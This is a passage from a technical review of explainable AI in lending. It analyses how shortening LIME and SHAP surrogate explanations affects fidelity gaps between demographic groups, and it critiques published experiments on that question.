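A smaller example shows what happens as features are removed one at a time. A linear black-box model uses savings (x₁), time at address (x₂) and income (x₃), with coefficients of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10, all in standardised units. Groups A and B are the same size and have the same average savings. Time at address averages +0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The table compares two cases, one where average income is 1 unit higher in group B and one where it is 1 unit higher in group A.

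| Features dropped | Absolute signed gap, income higher in B | Absolute signed gap, income higher in A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Income, time at address | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.22 |

If income is higher in group B, the income difference (0.10) nearly offsets the time-at-address difference (0.12), so the black box's parity gap is only 0.02. Dropping income removes this offset, which raises the surrogate's parity gap to 0.12, six times the black box's. Dropping time at address as well reduces the fidelity gap to 0.02, because the two dropped contributions nearly offset each other. Savings has the largest coefficient but doesn't affect the gap, because its average is the same in both groups.

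The fall from 0.10 to 0.02 does not mean the explanations have improved. If, within each group, the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the surrogate's typical (root mean square) error is 0.11 after the first removal, 0.16 after the second and 0.25 after the third. A lender that tracked only the signed gap would prefer the one-feature explanation to the two-feature one, even though the one-feature explanation has larger errors for everybody.

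In the second case, both features favour group A, and the gap never shrinks. In general, let G be the sum of b_j d_j over the features dropped so far, and let g be b_j d_j for the next feature. Dropping that feature changes the gap from |G| to |G + g|, so the gap narrows only if g has the opposite sign to G and is less than twice its size. G is zero when all the features are present, so the first removal of a feature with a nonzero g must open a gap. After that, the gap grows steadily if one group has the advantage on nearly every feature that matters, and rises and falls if the advantages are mixed.

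### Equal averages and unequal errors

Signed errors can cancel within a group, but squared errors cannot. If the lender drops a single feature, the mean squared residual in group g is

b² · [s_g² + (a_g − m)²]

where s_g is the feature's standard deviation in the group, a_g its average there and m its average over everyone. Unequal spread is therefore enough to create a gap. Suppose income has a coefficient of 0.10 and the same average in both groups, but a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B. Without income, the mean squared residual is 0.0025 in group A and 0.0225 in group B, nine times as large, while the signed gap is zero.

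When the lender drops several features, the correlations between them matter too. The variance of their combined contribution replaces b²s_g², and this variance is larger if the features tend to push a person's score the same way. For two features with coefficients of 0.10 and standard deviations of 1, the variance is 0.02 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. If ρ is +0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, the mean squared residual is 0.03 in the first and 0.01 in the second, even when each feature has the same average and spread in both groups.

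Squared error can also miss a difference between groups that the signed gap shows. In the three-feature example, the groups are equally far from the overall average, on opposite sides, so both have the same mean squared residual at every step.

Accuracy also depends on how many people in each group have scores close to the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.50 and a surrogate scores everyone in both groups too high by 0.05. If 20% of group A and 5% of group B have black-box scores from 0.45 up to 0.50, the surrogate gets the decision wrong for those people. Accuracy then differs by 15 points between the groups, even though the residuals, the part of the output that the surrogate drops, are identical.

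### When the remaining features can make up the loss

Truncation leaves the remaining attributions unchanged, so they cannot make up for the removed ones. Refitting a linear model to the black box's scores for real applicants can move part of a removed feature's effect to the remaining features. In Elena's case, it moved part of the effect of account age to time at address.

In the extreme case, the black box uses two features that duplicate each other, such as monthly and annual income. A refitted surrogate can drop one without losing fidelity, because no two real applicants have the same monthly income but different annual incomes. Truncated SHAP divides the effect between the two, so dropping one loses that feature's share of the score.

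Refitting usually compensates only partly for a dropped feature. In the three-feature example, the analyst drops income, which is higher in group B, and refits the other two coefficients. Applicants who have lived longer at their address are more often in group A, so they tend to have lower incomes. The coefficient for time at address therefore falls from 0.12 to 0.10, and the signed gap falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If time at address and income had a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group instead of 1, time at address would identify an applicant's group almost perfectly. The coefficient would then fall to 0.024 and the gap to 0.004.

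Refitting thus closes more of the signed gap when the remaining features are good proxies for group membership. A lender that removes such proxies from its explanations to avoid appearing to discriminate also removes the information that the surrogate needs to be right about both groups on average.

When a feature is removed from a LIME explanation, only the constant can adjust to compensate. The other features' coefficients cannot, because LIME alters each feature independently, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* notes.

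### With no features left

For truncated SHAP, the gap between groups can be worked out at both extremes for any black box. When the surrogate keeps every feature, local accuracy makes the gap zero. When it keeps none, it predicts the base value for everyone, and the gap depends on which of the three fidelity measures is used.

Each group's mean residual is the base value minus the group's average score. The base value is the same for both groups, so the gap between their mean residuals equals the gap between their average scores, which is the black box's parity gap in scores.

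When fidelity is measured by accuracy, a surrogate that outputs only the base value makes the same decision about everyone, because the base value lies on one side of the cutoff. Suppose the black box approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B. If the surrogate approves everyone, it agrees with the black box on 70% of group A and 55% of group B. If it refuses everyone, it agrees on 30% of group A and 45% of group B. Either way, the accuracy gap is 15 points, equal to the black box's parity gap in decisions.

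A constant score cannot rank anyone, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups and the gap is zero.

Balagopalan and colleagues report the parity gaps of their black boxes, which they define by predicted outcomes. For two groups, these gaps would equal the accuracy gaps of truncated SHAP explanations with no features. For the five racial groups in the law-school data, they would be equal only if both gaps were averaged over the same pairs of groups.

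| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census (sex) | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| Law school (race) | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Hospital records (sex) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Criminal justice (race) | 22.1 | 21.8 |

As features are removed, the accuracy gap for the hospital records ends low, so a large gap there would have to appear at an intermediate number of features and then shrink. On the other three datasets, the gap must eventually reach at least 13 points, however small it starts.

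Removing features can create a fidelity gap even when the black box has no parity gap. If the coefficient for income in the three-feature example were 0.12 instead of 0.10, with income higher in group B, the black box would have no parity gap in scores. The signed gap would still rise from zero to 0.12 when the lender dropped income, then return to zero when it also dropped time at address.

The AUROC gap is zero when the explanation keeps every feature and when it keeps none, so a gap that opens as features are removed must eventually close. Suppose the black box uses only savings and income, and that applicants in group A differ from each other mainly in savings and those in group B mainly in income. Dropping income leaves the ranking in group A almost intact but ruins the ranking in group B. Dropping savings too makes both rankings equally useless. A very short explanation may therefore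 have a small AUROC gap only because it is uninformative about both groups.

### Why LIME has different end points

LIME fits a separate surrogate for each applicant. With no features left, the surrogate's score is a constant equal to a weighted average of the black box's scores for that applicant's copies. This constant can differ between applicants, so the reasoning about SHAP's end points doesn't apply to LIME.

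How much the constant can compensate for dropped features depends on where the copies are centred. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a version of LIME that centres them on the query point. The copies' values for the dropped features then average out to the applicant's own, so for a linear black box the constant absorbs those features' whole effect. Apart from sampling noise, the residual at the query point is zero for every applicant, however many features the surrogate keeps.

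LIME's Python package centres the copies on the average applicant by default. Suppose the analyst switches off the division into ranges, so that LIME draws standardised features from a normal distribution. For a linear black box with M features, the constant absorbs a share

λ = 1 / (1 + 0.5625M)

of the dropped features' effect, because 0.5625M is the square of the package's default kernel width. With three features, λ is 0.37, so in the three-feature example the gap after dropping income is 0.063 rather than 0.10. With thirty features, λ is only 0.06, and LIME loses nearly as much as truncated SHAP. (If the analyst leaves the ranges on, the share for thirty features is below 1%.)

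With no features left, the AUROC gap for a linear black box is again zero, but this time because the AUROC is 1 in both groups, apart from sampling noise. Each applicant's constant equals the average score plus λ times the difference between her score and the average, so the constants rank applicants as the black box does, even though the explanations list no reasons.

Real black boxes are not linear, so the constant reflects how the scores curve around each applicant. If the scores curve more around applicants in one group, the residuals can differ between groups even when the copies are centred on the query point. Dropping features may widen or narrow that difference.

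### A shared set of features favours the larger group

If an analyst chooses one set of features for everyone by minimising the average error, a feature counts in proportion to how many people it affects, so a small group's most important feature can be left out.

Suppose 90% of applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed. The black box uses years with the current employer only for employees, where it moves scores up or down by 0.05. It uses business turnover only for the self-employed, where it moves scores up or down by 0.10. The explanation can include only one of these two features.

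| Feature kept | Squared error, employees | Squared error, self-employed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with employer | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Business turnover | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.00225 |

The analyst keeps years with employer because doing so gives the lower average error, but all of that error falls on the self-employed. Business turnover would be kept instead only if it moved their scores by more than 0.15, three times as much as years with employer moves those of employees. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the factor rises to about ten. Ranking features by their average absolute attribution puts small groups at a greater disadvantage, because it gives no extra weight to large effects. Business turnover would then have to move the scores of the self-employed nine times as much, rather than three.

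Selecting features separately for each applicant avoids this problem, because explanations for self-employed applicants can then include business turnover. However, truncated SHAP still replaces each dropped feature with its average over the background data, which is closer to the average of a larger group. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the background data, and their averages for a feature with a coefficient of 0.10 differ by one standard deviation. The overall average is 0.1 standard deviations from the larger group's average and 0.9 from the smaller group's. Dropping the feature for everyone gives a mean squared residual of 0.0101 in the larger group and 0.0181 in the smaller one.

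Researchers found a similar effect earlier in principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing data. PCA replaces many features with a few weighted combinations of them, chosen to minimize the average squared error in reconstructing the original data. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found that reconstruction error on a set of face photographs was higher for women than for men. The difference remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces with men and women equally likely, so unequal numbers were not the only reason for it.

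Samadi and colleagues separate two reasons why one group may have a larger error. Each group may compress well on its own but need a different combination of features, so that any shared choice favours one of them, or one group may be harder to compress whatever the choice. To tell these apart, they subtract from each group's error the smallest error it could have had if compressed separately. In the lending example, a feature chosen for the self-employed alone would leave them with no error, so all of their error comes from sharing a feature set with employees.

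Later work on PCA supports the idea that the weight given to each group matters. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under a technical condition, a version of PCA that also limits the worst-served group's excess error is the same as ordinary PCA with different group weights. How the data are represented also matters. *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy* (2024) turned each text into a list of numbers before PCA by either averaging its word vectors or taking the most extreme value in each position. On texts grouped by gender or ethnicity, averaging led to unequal reconstruction errors and extreme values did not. On another dataset, the error was lower for Muslims than for Hindus with extreme values, but the mean error was lower for Hindus with averaging. The group sizes were the same for both methods, so size alone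 cannot explain which group lost more.

The evidence on surrogates is similarly mixed. Balagopalan and colleagues list the group for which the surrogate was least faithful in each of 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate. It was the largest group in seven cases, the smallest in six, and a middle-sized racial group in the other three. On the hospital records, it was always the sex with fewer patients. These surrogates differ in more than their number of features, so the list does not directly test the argument about shared features, but it shows that other influences can outweigh group size.

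### Reliance spread over more features

Choosing features separately for each applicant does not guarantee equal fidelity either, because a fixed number of features accounts for less of a score that depends slightly on many features than of one that depends mostly on a few.

In this example, two groups have the same average score, and every applicant was refused with a score 0.30 below the base value. In group A, four features lower the score by 0.20, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. In group B, six features lower it by 0.05 each. The table gives the residual of a truncated SHAP explanation, which shows only each applicant's largest attributions.

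| Features shown | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Choosing different features would not help group B, because all six matter equally. In Samadi and colleagues' terms, this group is harder to compress. The gap is largest at two features and disappears at zero, because an explanation with no features explains nothing for either group.

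KernelSHAP with a feature limit would hide this gap at the query point. If the black box is additive, KernelSHAP divides the missing amount equally among the features it keeps, as it did for Elena. With a limit of two, the attributions in group A would change from −0.20 and −0.06 to −0.22 and −0.08, while those in group B would triple from −0.05 to −0.15. An applicant in group B who acted on her explanation would gain a third of what it led her to expect.

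Dai and colleagues offer some support for this argument. They point out that a model may use more features for one group than for another, and that forcing explanations to be equally sparse could then greatly reduce fidelity. They did not test this by varying the number of features, but they did count the attributions above 0.01 in each explanation. The count differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, including four of the six that used SHAP. Their definition includes only positive attributions, so some of the differences may reflect the direction of the features' effects rather than how many features the model uses.

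Six of those 11 combinations involved logistic regression, so the difference can occur without a complex model. Logistic regression uses the same coefficients for everyone, but its attributions depend on how far an applicant is from the average on each feature. An applicant who is slightly unusual on many features gets many small attributions, while one who is very unusual on a single feature gets one large attribution.

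Dhaini and colleagues also found differences in language models. The concentration of attributions, measured by the Gini index, differed significantly between men and women in 70% of runs on their matched sentence pairs and 65% of runs on criminal-justice records converted to text. The difference was large enough to matter, by their standard, in 53% and 38% of runs, respectively.

Some of this comes from the explanation methods rather than the models. On the sentence pairs, four gradient-based methods rarely found a difference in concentration for RoBERTa, the largest model tested, while LIME and SHAP almost always did. If the model relied on more words for one gender, all the methods should tend to show it. More evenly spread attributions in one group therefore do not prove that the black box uses more features for that group. Truncating those explanations will still discard more of the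 attributions, whatever the cause of the spread.

### The comparison with compressed neural networks

A surrogate is in some ways a compressed version of the black box, and research on compressed neural networks found that compression harmed some groups more than others before anyone measured such differences in explanations. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then compressed them by setting 95% of the weights to zero, which is called pruning. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the network wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54% of its original value, compared with 6.32% for everyone else.

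Hooker and colleagues connect this to how rare blond men are in the training data. Blond men make up 0.85% of the photographs, while blond people who are not men make up 14%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices performance on rare cases to preserve overall performance, much as a shared feature set may leave out business turnover.

In their results, the gap between groups also depends heavily on the measure. The 49.54% increase was from a very low rate, 0.93%, to about 1.4%. The rate at which the network missed blond hair rose by only 8.41% of its original value for men and by 40.30% for everyone else. The total error rate, which counts both kinds of mistake, rose by almost the same proportion in the two groups, 24.49% and 24.67%, so someone who looked only at that rate might conclude that pruning had affected both groups equally.

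Unequal losses from pruning do not seem inevitable. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if they were pruned suitably and then trained further. The extra training lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones. Refitting a surrogate lets its remaining coefficients compensate in a similar way, but four coefficients can compensate for far less than millions of weights can.

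## Experiments that vary the number of features

Balagopalan and colleagues appear to have published the only experiment that shortens surrogate explanations step by step and records the fidelity gap between groups at each length. It was a small part of their 2022 study. They measured the gaps with all the features on four datasets, then with fewer features on two of them. The gaps for LIME and SHAP generally grew as the number of features fell. On the hospital records, they grew by a few percentage points at most, and chance could account for much of that.

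### Four datasets and two black boxes

The datasets differ considerably in how many features can be removed. The third column shows the number of features after conversion to yes-or-no columns.

| Dataset | Variables | Columns | Cases | Predicted outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 9 | 33 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes |
| Law school | 8 | 14 | 20,427 | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups |
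| Hospital records | 49 | 49 | 21,139 | Death in intensive care | Two sexes |
| Criminal justice | 6 | 7 | 6,150 | Reoffending | Two racial groups |

Balagopalan and colleagues split each dataset at random, using half of the cases to train the black boxes, 30% to train the surrogates, 10% to tune the surrogates and 10% to test all the models. The test sets contain about 4,900 people for Adult, 2,100 for the hospital data and 615 for the criminal-justice data.

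On each dataset they trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 200 units. Neither used the attribute that defined the groups (sex or race) as an input. LIME drew 5,000 altered copies of each test case, and SHAP used 50 random samples. They fitted two global surrogates, an additive model and a shallow decision tree, to the black box's yes-or-no decisions. They repeated each measurement five times and scored the local surrogates only at the query point.

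### Gaps with all the features

LIME's gaps ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points when every feature was available. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Black box | Overall fidelity (AUROC) | Maximum gap from the average (accuracy) | Mean gap (accuracy) | Mean gap (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | Logistic regression | 99.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
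| Adult census | Neural network | 95.7 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 100.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Law school | Neural network | 93.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Hospital records | Logistic regression | 84.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Hospital records | Neural network | 92.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Criminal justice | Logistic regression | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Criminal justice | Neural network | 99.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

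The figures in the paper's introduction don't match these results well. The introduction reports gaps between groups of up to 7%, which roughly fits LIME's largest AUROC gap (6.6 points) but not its largest accuracy gap (20.6 points). The paper's main results also include a larger AUROC gap of 8.1 points, for the decision tree that imitated the logistic regression on the hospital records. The introduction's other figure, 21%, is the maximum gap from the average on the law-school data.

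That law-school figure also depends on how Balagopalan and colleagues trained the black box. It comes from resampled training data, in which half of the students fail the bar exam. When they trained the neural network on the original data instead, LIME's mean accuracy gap fell from 12.2 points to 2.9. For the logistic regression, the same change raised the gap from 1.5 points to 4.6.

They suggest that LIME's AUROC gaps tend to be smaller for logistic regression than for neural networks because a linear surrogate suits logistic regression better. The results on three of the datasets fit this explanation. On the hospital records, however, LIME matched the logistic regression less closely than it matched the neural network and had a larger AUROC gap for it, though the logistic regression predicted so few deaths that its AUROC results are uncertain.

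The next table compares all four methods on the neural networks, by mean accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 20.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Law school | 12.2 | 0 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Hospital records | 1.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Criminal justice | 2.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

SHAP's zeros follow from its local accuracy property. In the Adult row, a single additive model for the whole dataset had a gap of 2.4 points, while LIME, which fits a new surrogate to each person, had a gap of 20.6. The additive model also had higher overall fidelity (98.8% by AUROC, against 95.7% for LIME). Both sexes' predictions in this census data can therefore be imitated well, so most of LIME's gap must come from how it fits its surrogates. One possible cause is its default weighting, which gives a lot of weight to altered copies very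 unlike the person being explained. These results were obtained with no limit on the number of features, so sparsity cannot have caused the largest gap in the study.

### Gaps with fewer features

In the main test, Balagopalan and colleagues varied the number of features in explanations of the neural network trained on the hospital records, and plotted the difference in AUROC between men and women. For both LIME and SHAP, the difference was larger when the explanations used fewer features. For the global surrogates, the difference changed with the number of features but in no consistent direction, although for the decision tree it could be larger with about 15 features than with more.

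An appendix adds two more sets of curves. The accuracy gaps on the hospital records were also often larger with fewer features, especially for LIME and SHAP. The AUROC gaps on the Adult data showed a similar pattern to those on the hospital records. The paper mentions similar trends on "other datasets", but Adult is the only other one in the appendix. The appendix does not plot the law-school data, where LIME's AUROC gap was largest to begin with.

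The paper shows the results of the sweep only as curves. For the hospital records, the axis for the AUROC gap runs from 0 to 5 points. LIME's gap was 1.7 points with all 49 features, so removing features can have added at most about 3.3 points. SHAP's gap started at zero, so it can have grown by at most about 5. The paper concludes that sparsity "alone may contribute to substantially worse fidelity gaps". That may be true, but 3.3 points is small compared with the 20.6-point accuracy gap that LIME had on the Adult data with all features included.

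SHAP's gap is zero with all the features, so any change from there must be an increase. It would be more useful to know how fast the gap grows as features are removed, at how many features it is largest, and whether it ever shrinks. If the SHAP explanations were truncated, the AUROC gap must eventually shrink, because it is zero again when no features are left, so removing features can widen the gap over only part of the range.

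The published accuracy curves also omit Adult, the most interesting case, where SHAP's gap would have to rise from zero to 16.1 points as features are removed. They cover the hospital records, where a truncated SHAP explanation with no features would have a gap of only 2.0 points, the neural network's parity gap.

On Adult, removing every feature might instead narrow LIME's accuracy gap, although the explanation would be useless. If LIME's copies centre on the average person, as they do by default in the Python package, an explanation with no features gives everyone nearly the same score. The gap would then also be about 16.1 points, down from 20.6 with all the features. This calculation does not hold for the version of LIME that Balagopalan and colleagues describe, which centres the copies on the query point.

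The results for the decision tree may be mixed because training a shallow tree already selects only a few of the available features. A tree with three levels of splits can use at most seven features, whether 15 or 49 are available. Reducing the number available may therefore change which features the tree uses without making it sparser. The paper describes its trees as shallow but does not give their depth, so the number of features they used at each point on the curve is unknown.

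### How SHAP lost its features

The sweep's results for SHAP are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how the features were removed. It mentions only "using a subset of features to train the explanation model". The instructions for the public code, on the MLforHealth GitHub account, include a setting for the number of features. Their example limits a LIME explanation of a logistic regression on the Adult data to five features, but they do not describe what the setting does to SHAP.

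The gap grew, which rules out two ways of limiting the number of features. KernelSHAP's built-in feature limit preserves local accuracy, so it would have left the gap at zero. Preselecting a subset of features and keeping the person's own values for the rest would also have left it at zero. Balagopalan and colleagues must therefore have used a method that makes the explanation's output differ from the model's, such as truncating each explanation or preselecting features and giving the others background values.

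Truncation and preselection can favour different groups. Truncation mainly hurts people whose scores depend slightly on many features, while a preselected set can also leave out a feature that matters only to a small group. A lender trying to avoid the problem would need to know which procedure caused it, because choosing features separately for each applicant would not help if the cause is truncation.

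SHAP also used 50 random samples. If these are coalitions, the regression on the hospital records had to estimate 49 attributions from about as many observations, so the attributions would be very noisy, although their sum would still be exact. The errors cancel when all the attributions are included, so they don't reduce fidelity at the query point, but they no longer cancel once some attributions are removed. Part of the lost fidelity could then come from poor estimates rather than from the removed features.

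The full SHAP explanations may also have been sparse already. In 2022, KernelSHAP selected features by default if it had sampled only a small fraction of the possible coalitions, and 50 is a tiny fraction of what 49 features allow. But the paper's wording could also mean that the 50 samples are background patients, whose values stand in for missing features. In that case, KernelSHAP could have sampled far more coalitions.

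### Lower fidelity, chance and a wider gap

Removing features usually lowers fidelity for everyone, which can widen the gap between groups without changing the ratio of their error rates. Suppose a surrogate gets the black box's decision wrong for 4% of men and 2% of women. If a shorter explanation triples both rates, to 12% and 6%, the gap grows from 2 points to 6, but men are still twice as likely as women to get a wrong explanation. Whether this is more unfair depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters more. The plots by Balagopalan and colleagues show only the difference, so a reader cannot tell whether the ratio also changed.

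Lower fidelity also makes the measured gap more sensitive to chance. The hospital test set has about 2,114 patients. If half are men, half are women, and the surrogate is equally faithful to both, any measured accuracy gap comes only from which patients are in the test set. That gap averages about 0.5 points when the surrogate agrees with the black box for 98% of patients, and about 1.0 point when agreement falls to 90%.

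The effect is larger for AUROC because the neural network predicted death for only about 8% of the patients, or roughly 85 of each sex. A standard approximation for the sampling error of AUROC gives these expected gaps when the two groups have the same true fidelity:

| True AUROC fidelity in both groups | Expected gap from chance |
|---|---|
| 92.6% (LIME's overall figure) | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 3.3 points |

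LIME's gap with all the features was 1.7 points, less than chance alone would typically produce. An increase of about a point as features are removed is also roughly what chance would produce if fidelity fell to 80%. Repeating the measurement five times does not remove this chance variation if the repetitions share the same test patients, as the reported standard deviations suggest. The hospital sweep is therefore compatible with either a real effect of sparsity on the gap or no effect.

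The Adult data offer a better test than the hospital records. The test set is more than twice as large, and the neural network gave a positive prediction to about a fifth of the people in it. By the same approximation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.0 point on average, while LIME's measured gap was 3.0 points. The gap with all the features is therefore probably real, and a clear increase from that level would be more convincing than one on the hospital records.

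Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gaps with all the features were greater than zero. They write that using fewer features increases SHAP's gaps "significantly", but they do not name a test of the trend. They could test it by redrawing the test patients many times with replacement, computing the gap with five features and with all 49 each time, and counting how often the gap was larger with five. Reporting each group's fidelity with five features and with all 49 would show whether the groups lost fidelity at different rates.

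LIME's settings may also have affected the shape of its curve. By default, the package switches to a different method of choosing features when the limit is six or fewer. If the sweep kept that default, its shortest explanations differ from the rest in both the number of features and how they were chosen, so a jump at the left end of the curve could come from the change in method rather than from sparsity.

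The sweep's published plots cover only neural networks. A sweep on logistic regression would have been a stronger check on the mechanism, because the model's score before conversion to a probability is a sum of feature contributions. For truncated SHAP computed on that score, the signed gap depends only on the coefficients and group averages of the dropped features. An analyst could therefore calculate the expected curve beforehand and compare it with the measured one.

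The sweep scored local surrogates only at the query point, so it also cannot show whether shorter explanations were worse at predicting how the black box would respond if someone's circumstances changed.

### Studies that keep the number of features fixed

Dai and colleagues studied unequal explanation quality at the same time, with data on German loans, Portuguese students and US criminal defendants. They used the top five features in all their fidelity tests, so their results don't show how gaps between groups change with the number of features. When they added noise to the other features, they found significant differences in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, black box and explanation method, seven of which involved neural networks.

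They also checked how many of an explanation's top five features were among the five largest weights of a logistic regression. The groups differed significantly in 2 of 18 combinations, both on the German loan data, one with SHAP and the other with a gradient-based method. This check can penalize correct SHAP explanations. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the score of an applicant who is exactly average on it, so a correct SHAP explanation may leave it out. A group with more such applicants would seem to get worse explanations.

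In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022) hide only the most important feature and measure how much less accurate the model's predictions become, counting a larger drop as a better explanation. They then compare the groups' average drops, using only the cases with the best scores. This is a different kind of fidelity because it involves the true outcomes, and it is sensitive to how many features a prediction depends on. If the model relies on one feature for group A and six for group B, hiding one feature will reduce accuracy more in group A even when both groups' explanations are perfect. Repeating the comparison with two, four and six hidden features would show whether the groups differ in explanation quality or only in how many features the model relies on.

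In 2025, Dhaini and colleagues counted three earlier studies of such disparities, all on tabular data: Balagopalan et al. (2022), Dai et al. (2022), and *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024). The 2024 study measures LIME's gaps on simulated data and on the Adult dataset, varying the data and the black box but not the length of the explanation. Popoola and Sheppard describe a healthcare study in which LIME and SHAP explanations had lower fidelity and stability for minority patients. That study is evidence that gaps exist, but it doesn't show how explanation length affects them.

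No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the sweep or reported fidelity by group at several explanation lengths. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* comes close. It varies k from one to eight and includes data on criminal defendants, but it does not compare groups. It explains only ten predictions per dataset, so splitting its results by race would leave only a few people in each group. Comparing groups would require rerunning the experiment with many more query points.

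The most recent related evidence concerns explanations that language models shorten on their own. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the models turned SHAP values into prose and nearly always mentioned the three most important features, but they covered the secondary ones less evenly. With access to an applicant's race, the models mentioned 14.7% of the secondary features on average in explanations for non-white applicants, compared with 28.0% without it. One reason was that the models often added a statement denying discrimination, and explanations with this statement covered fewer features (10.7%, against 23.6% without it).

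In this study one group gets shorter explanations, whereas the 2022 sweep set the same limit for everyone. The study does not measure how well a surrogate with only the mentioned features would match the black box, so it does not show whether the shorter explanations are less faithful. It does show that if a language model writes the final text, a lender could set the same k for everyone and still send some applicants fewer reasons. Withholding race from the models removed most of that difference, but they still made errors about the direction of a feature's effect.

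## Other causes of unequal fidelity

LIME had a 20.6-point accuracy gap on the Adult census data even though its explanations used every feature, so sparsity cannot account for the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate may fit a black box badly: the two may be different kinds of model, they may have learned from different data, or the surrogate may be sparse, using fewer features. Researchers have tested several causes other than sparsity directly, mostly on small tabular datasets and later on text.

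### Four properties of the training data

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* uses simulated data to test which properties of the data widen LIME's fidelity gaps between groups. Each simulation has 20,000 cases with a group label, two features called L and C, and a yes-or-no outcome. The black-box models are logistic regressions and neural networks, with or without the group label as an input. LIME used every feature, so its explanations left none out, and with at most three features they were shorter than a notice with four reasons.

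The simulations vary four things:

- **Sample size** is the number of training cases from each group. The disadvantaged group's share of the training data ranged from 5% to 50%.
- **Covariate shift** means that a group's features are distributed differently in the training data and in the test data. For the disadvantaged group, the training data lacked cases with low values of L, as if a lender had trained its model only on self-employed applicants with a high turnover.
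- **Concept shift** here means that the same features predict different outcomes in the two groups. For example, a long time at one address might predict repayment in one group and default in the other.
- **An omitted variable** is a feature that affects the outcome but that the black box does not receive. In this simulation it was C.

| Property varied | Largest mean accuracy gap for a neural network |
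|---|---|
| Concept shift | 27.63 points |
| Covariate shift | 4.52 points |
| Sample size | 1.6 points |
| Omitted variable | 1.6 points |

The 27.63-point gap seems to come from the network that did not receive the group label. For the network that did, the gap under the same strong concept shift was 5.92 points. The formula behind the simulation suggests why. Under strong concept shift, the outcome becomes more likely as L rises in the advantaged group and less likely as L rises in the disadvantaged group. L is also 0.7 higher on average in the advantaged group at any given value of C, with little random variation, so a network can largely predict someone's group from L and C. Its scores then have to rise with L in one region and fall with L in a neighbouring one. LIME, which by default spreads its copies over the whole dataset, fits a single slope across both regions.

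Logistic regression cannot learn opposite slopes for two groups unless it includes an interaction term. LIME's linear surrogate therefore matched it closely, and the fidelity gap between groups never exceeded 0.55 points under moderate or strong concept shift. But the regression predicted outcomes less equally for the two groups as the shift grew. A small fidelity gap may mean only that the black box is too simple to capture how the groups differ.

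The effect of giving the black box the group label depends on whether the label adds information to the other features. In the covariate-shift simulation it added none, and including it raised the network's gap from 0.84 to 4.46 points when only a fifth of the range of L overlapped, probably because the network learned a false connection between group and outcome from the incomplete data. With full overlap, the gap was 0.18 points with or without the label. US lenders are generally not allowed to use sex or race as inputs, so their models resemble the version without the label, which did better under covariate shift and much worse under concept shift.

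A group's small size did not by itself make the gap much larger. The gap for the network without the label was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or half of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that gaps remained on real data after they trained black boxes on equal numbers from each group. Both results concern the data used to train the black box, and neither tests whether a small group gets lower fidelity when an analyst chooses one short list of features for everybody.

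The omitted-variable simulation removes C from the black box, and LIME then explains everything the black box uses. This does not test sparse explanations, because when a lender shortens an explanation, the black box still uses the missing features. The two situations are alike only in that other features may stand in for the missing one. As the direct effect of C on the outcome grew from 0.5 to 1.5, the fidelity gap between groups rose from 0.27 to 1.55 points for the network without C but stayed near 0.1 for the network with C. Removing an important input can therefore leave a network whose behaviour is harder to imitate equally well for both groups. The simulation does not measure how much fidelity a four-feature explanation of a thirty-feature network would lose.

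### Mixed results on the Adult data

The same study repeats the tests on the Adult data, with men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes are harder to predict. According to its abstract, the findings on concept shift and omitted variables are consistent with the simulations. The results are mostly the reverse. Leaving nationality out of the neural network reduced the mean gap between men and women from 0.083 to 0.070 (8.3 to 7.0 points), and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. In the simulation, leaving out a feature had widened the gap. The study's own results section acknowledges this difference, although the discussion later describes the two results as similar. (The prose also gives the figures as 2.7% and 2.29%, which come from the column for the maximum gap from the average.)

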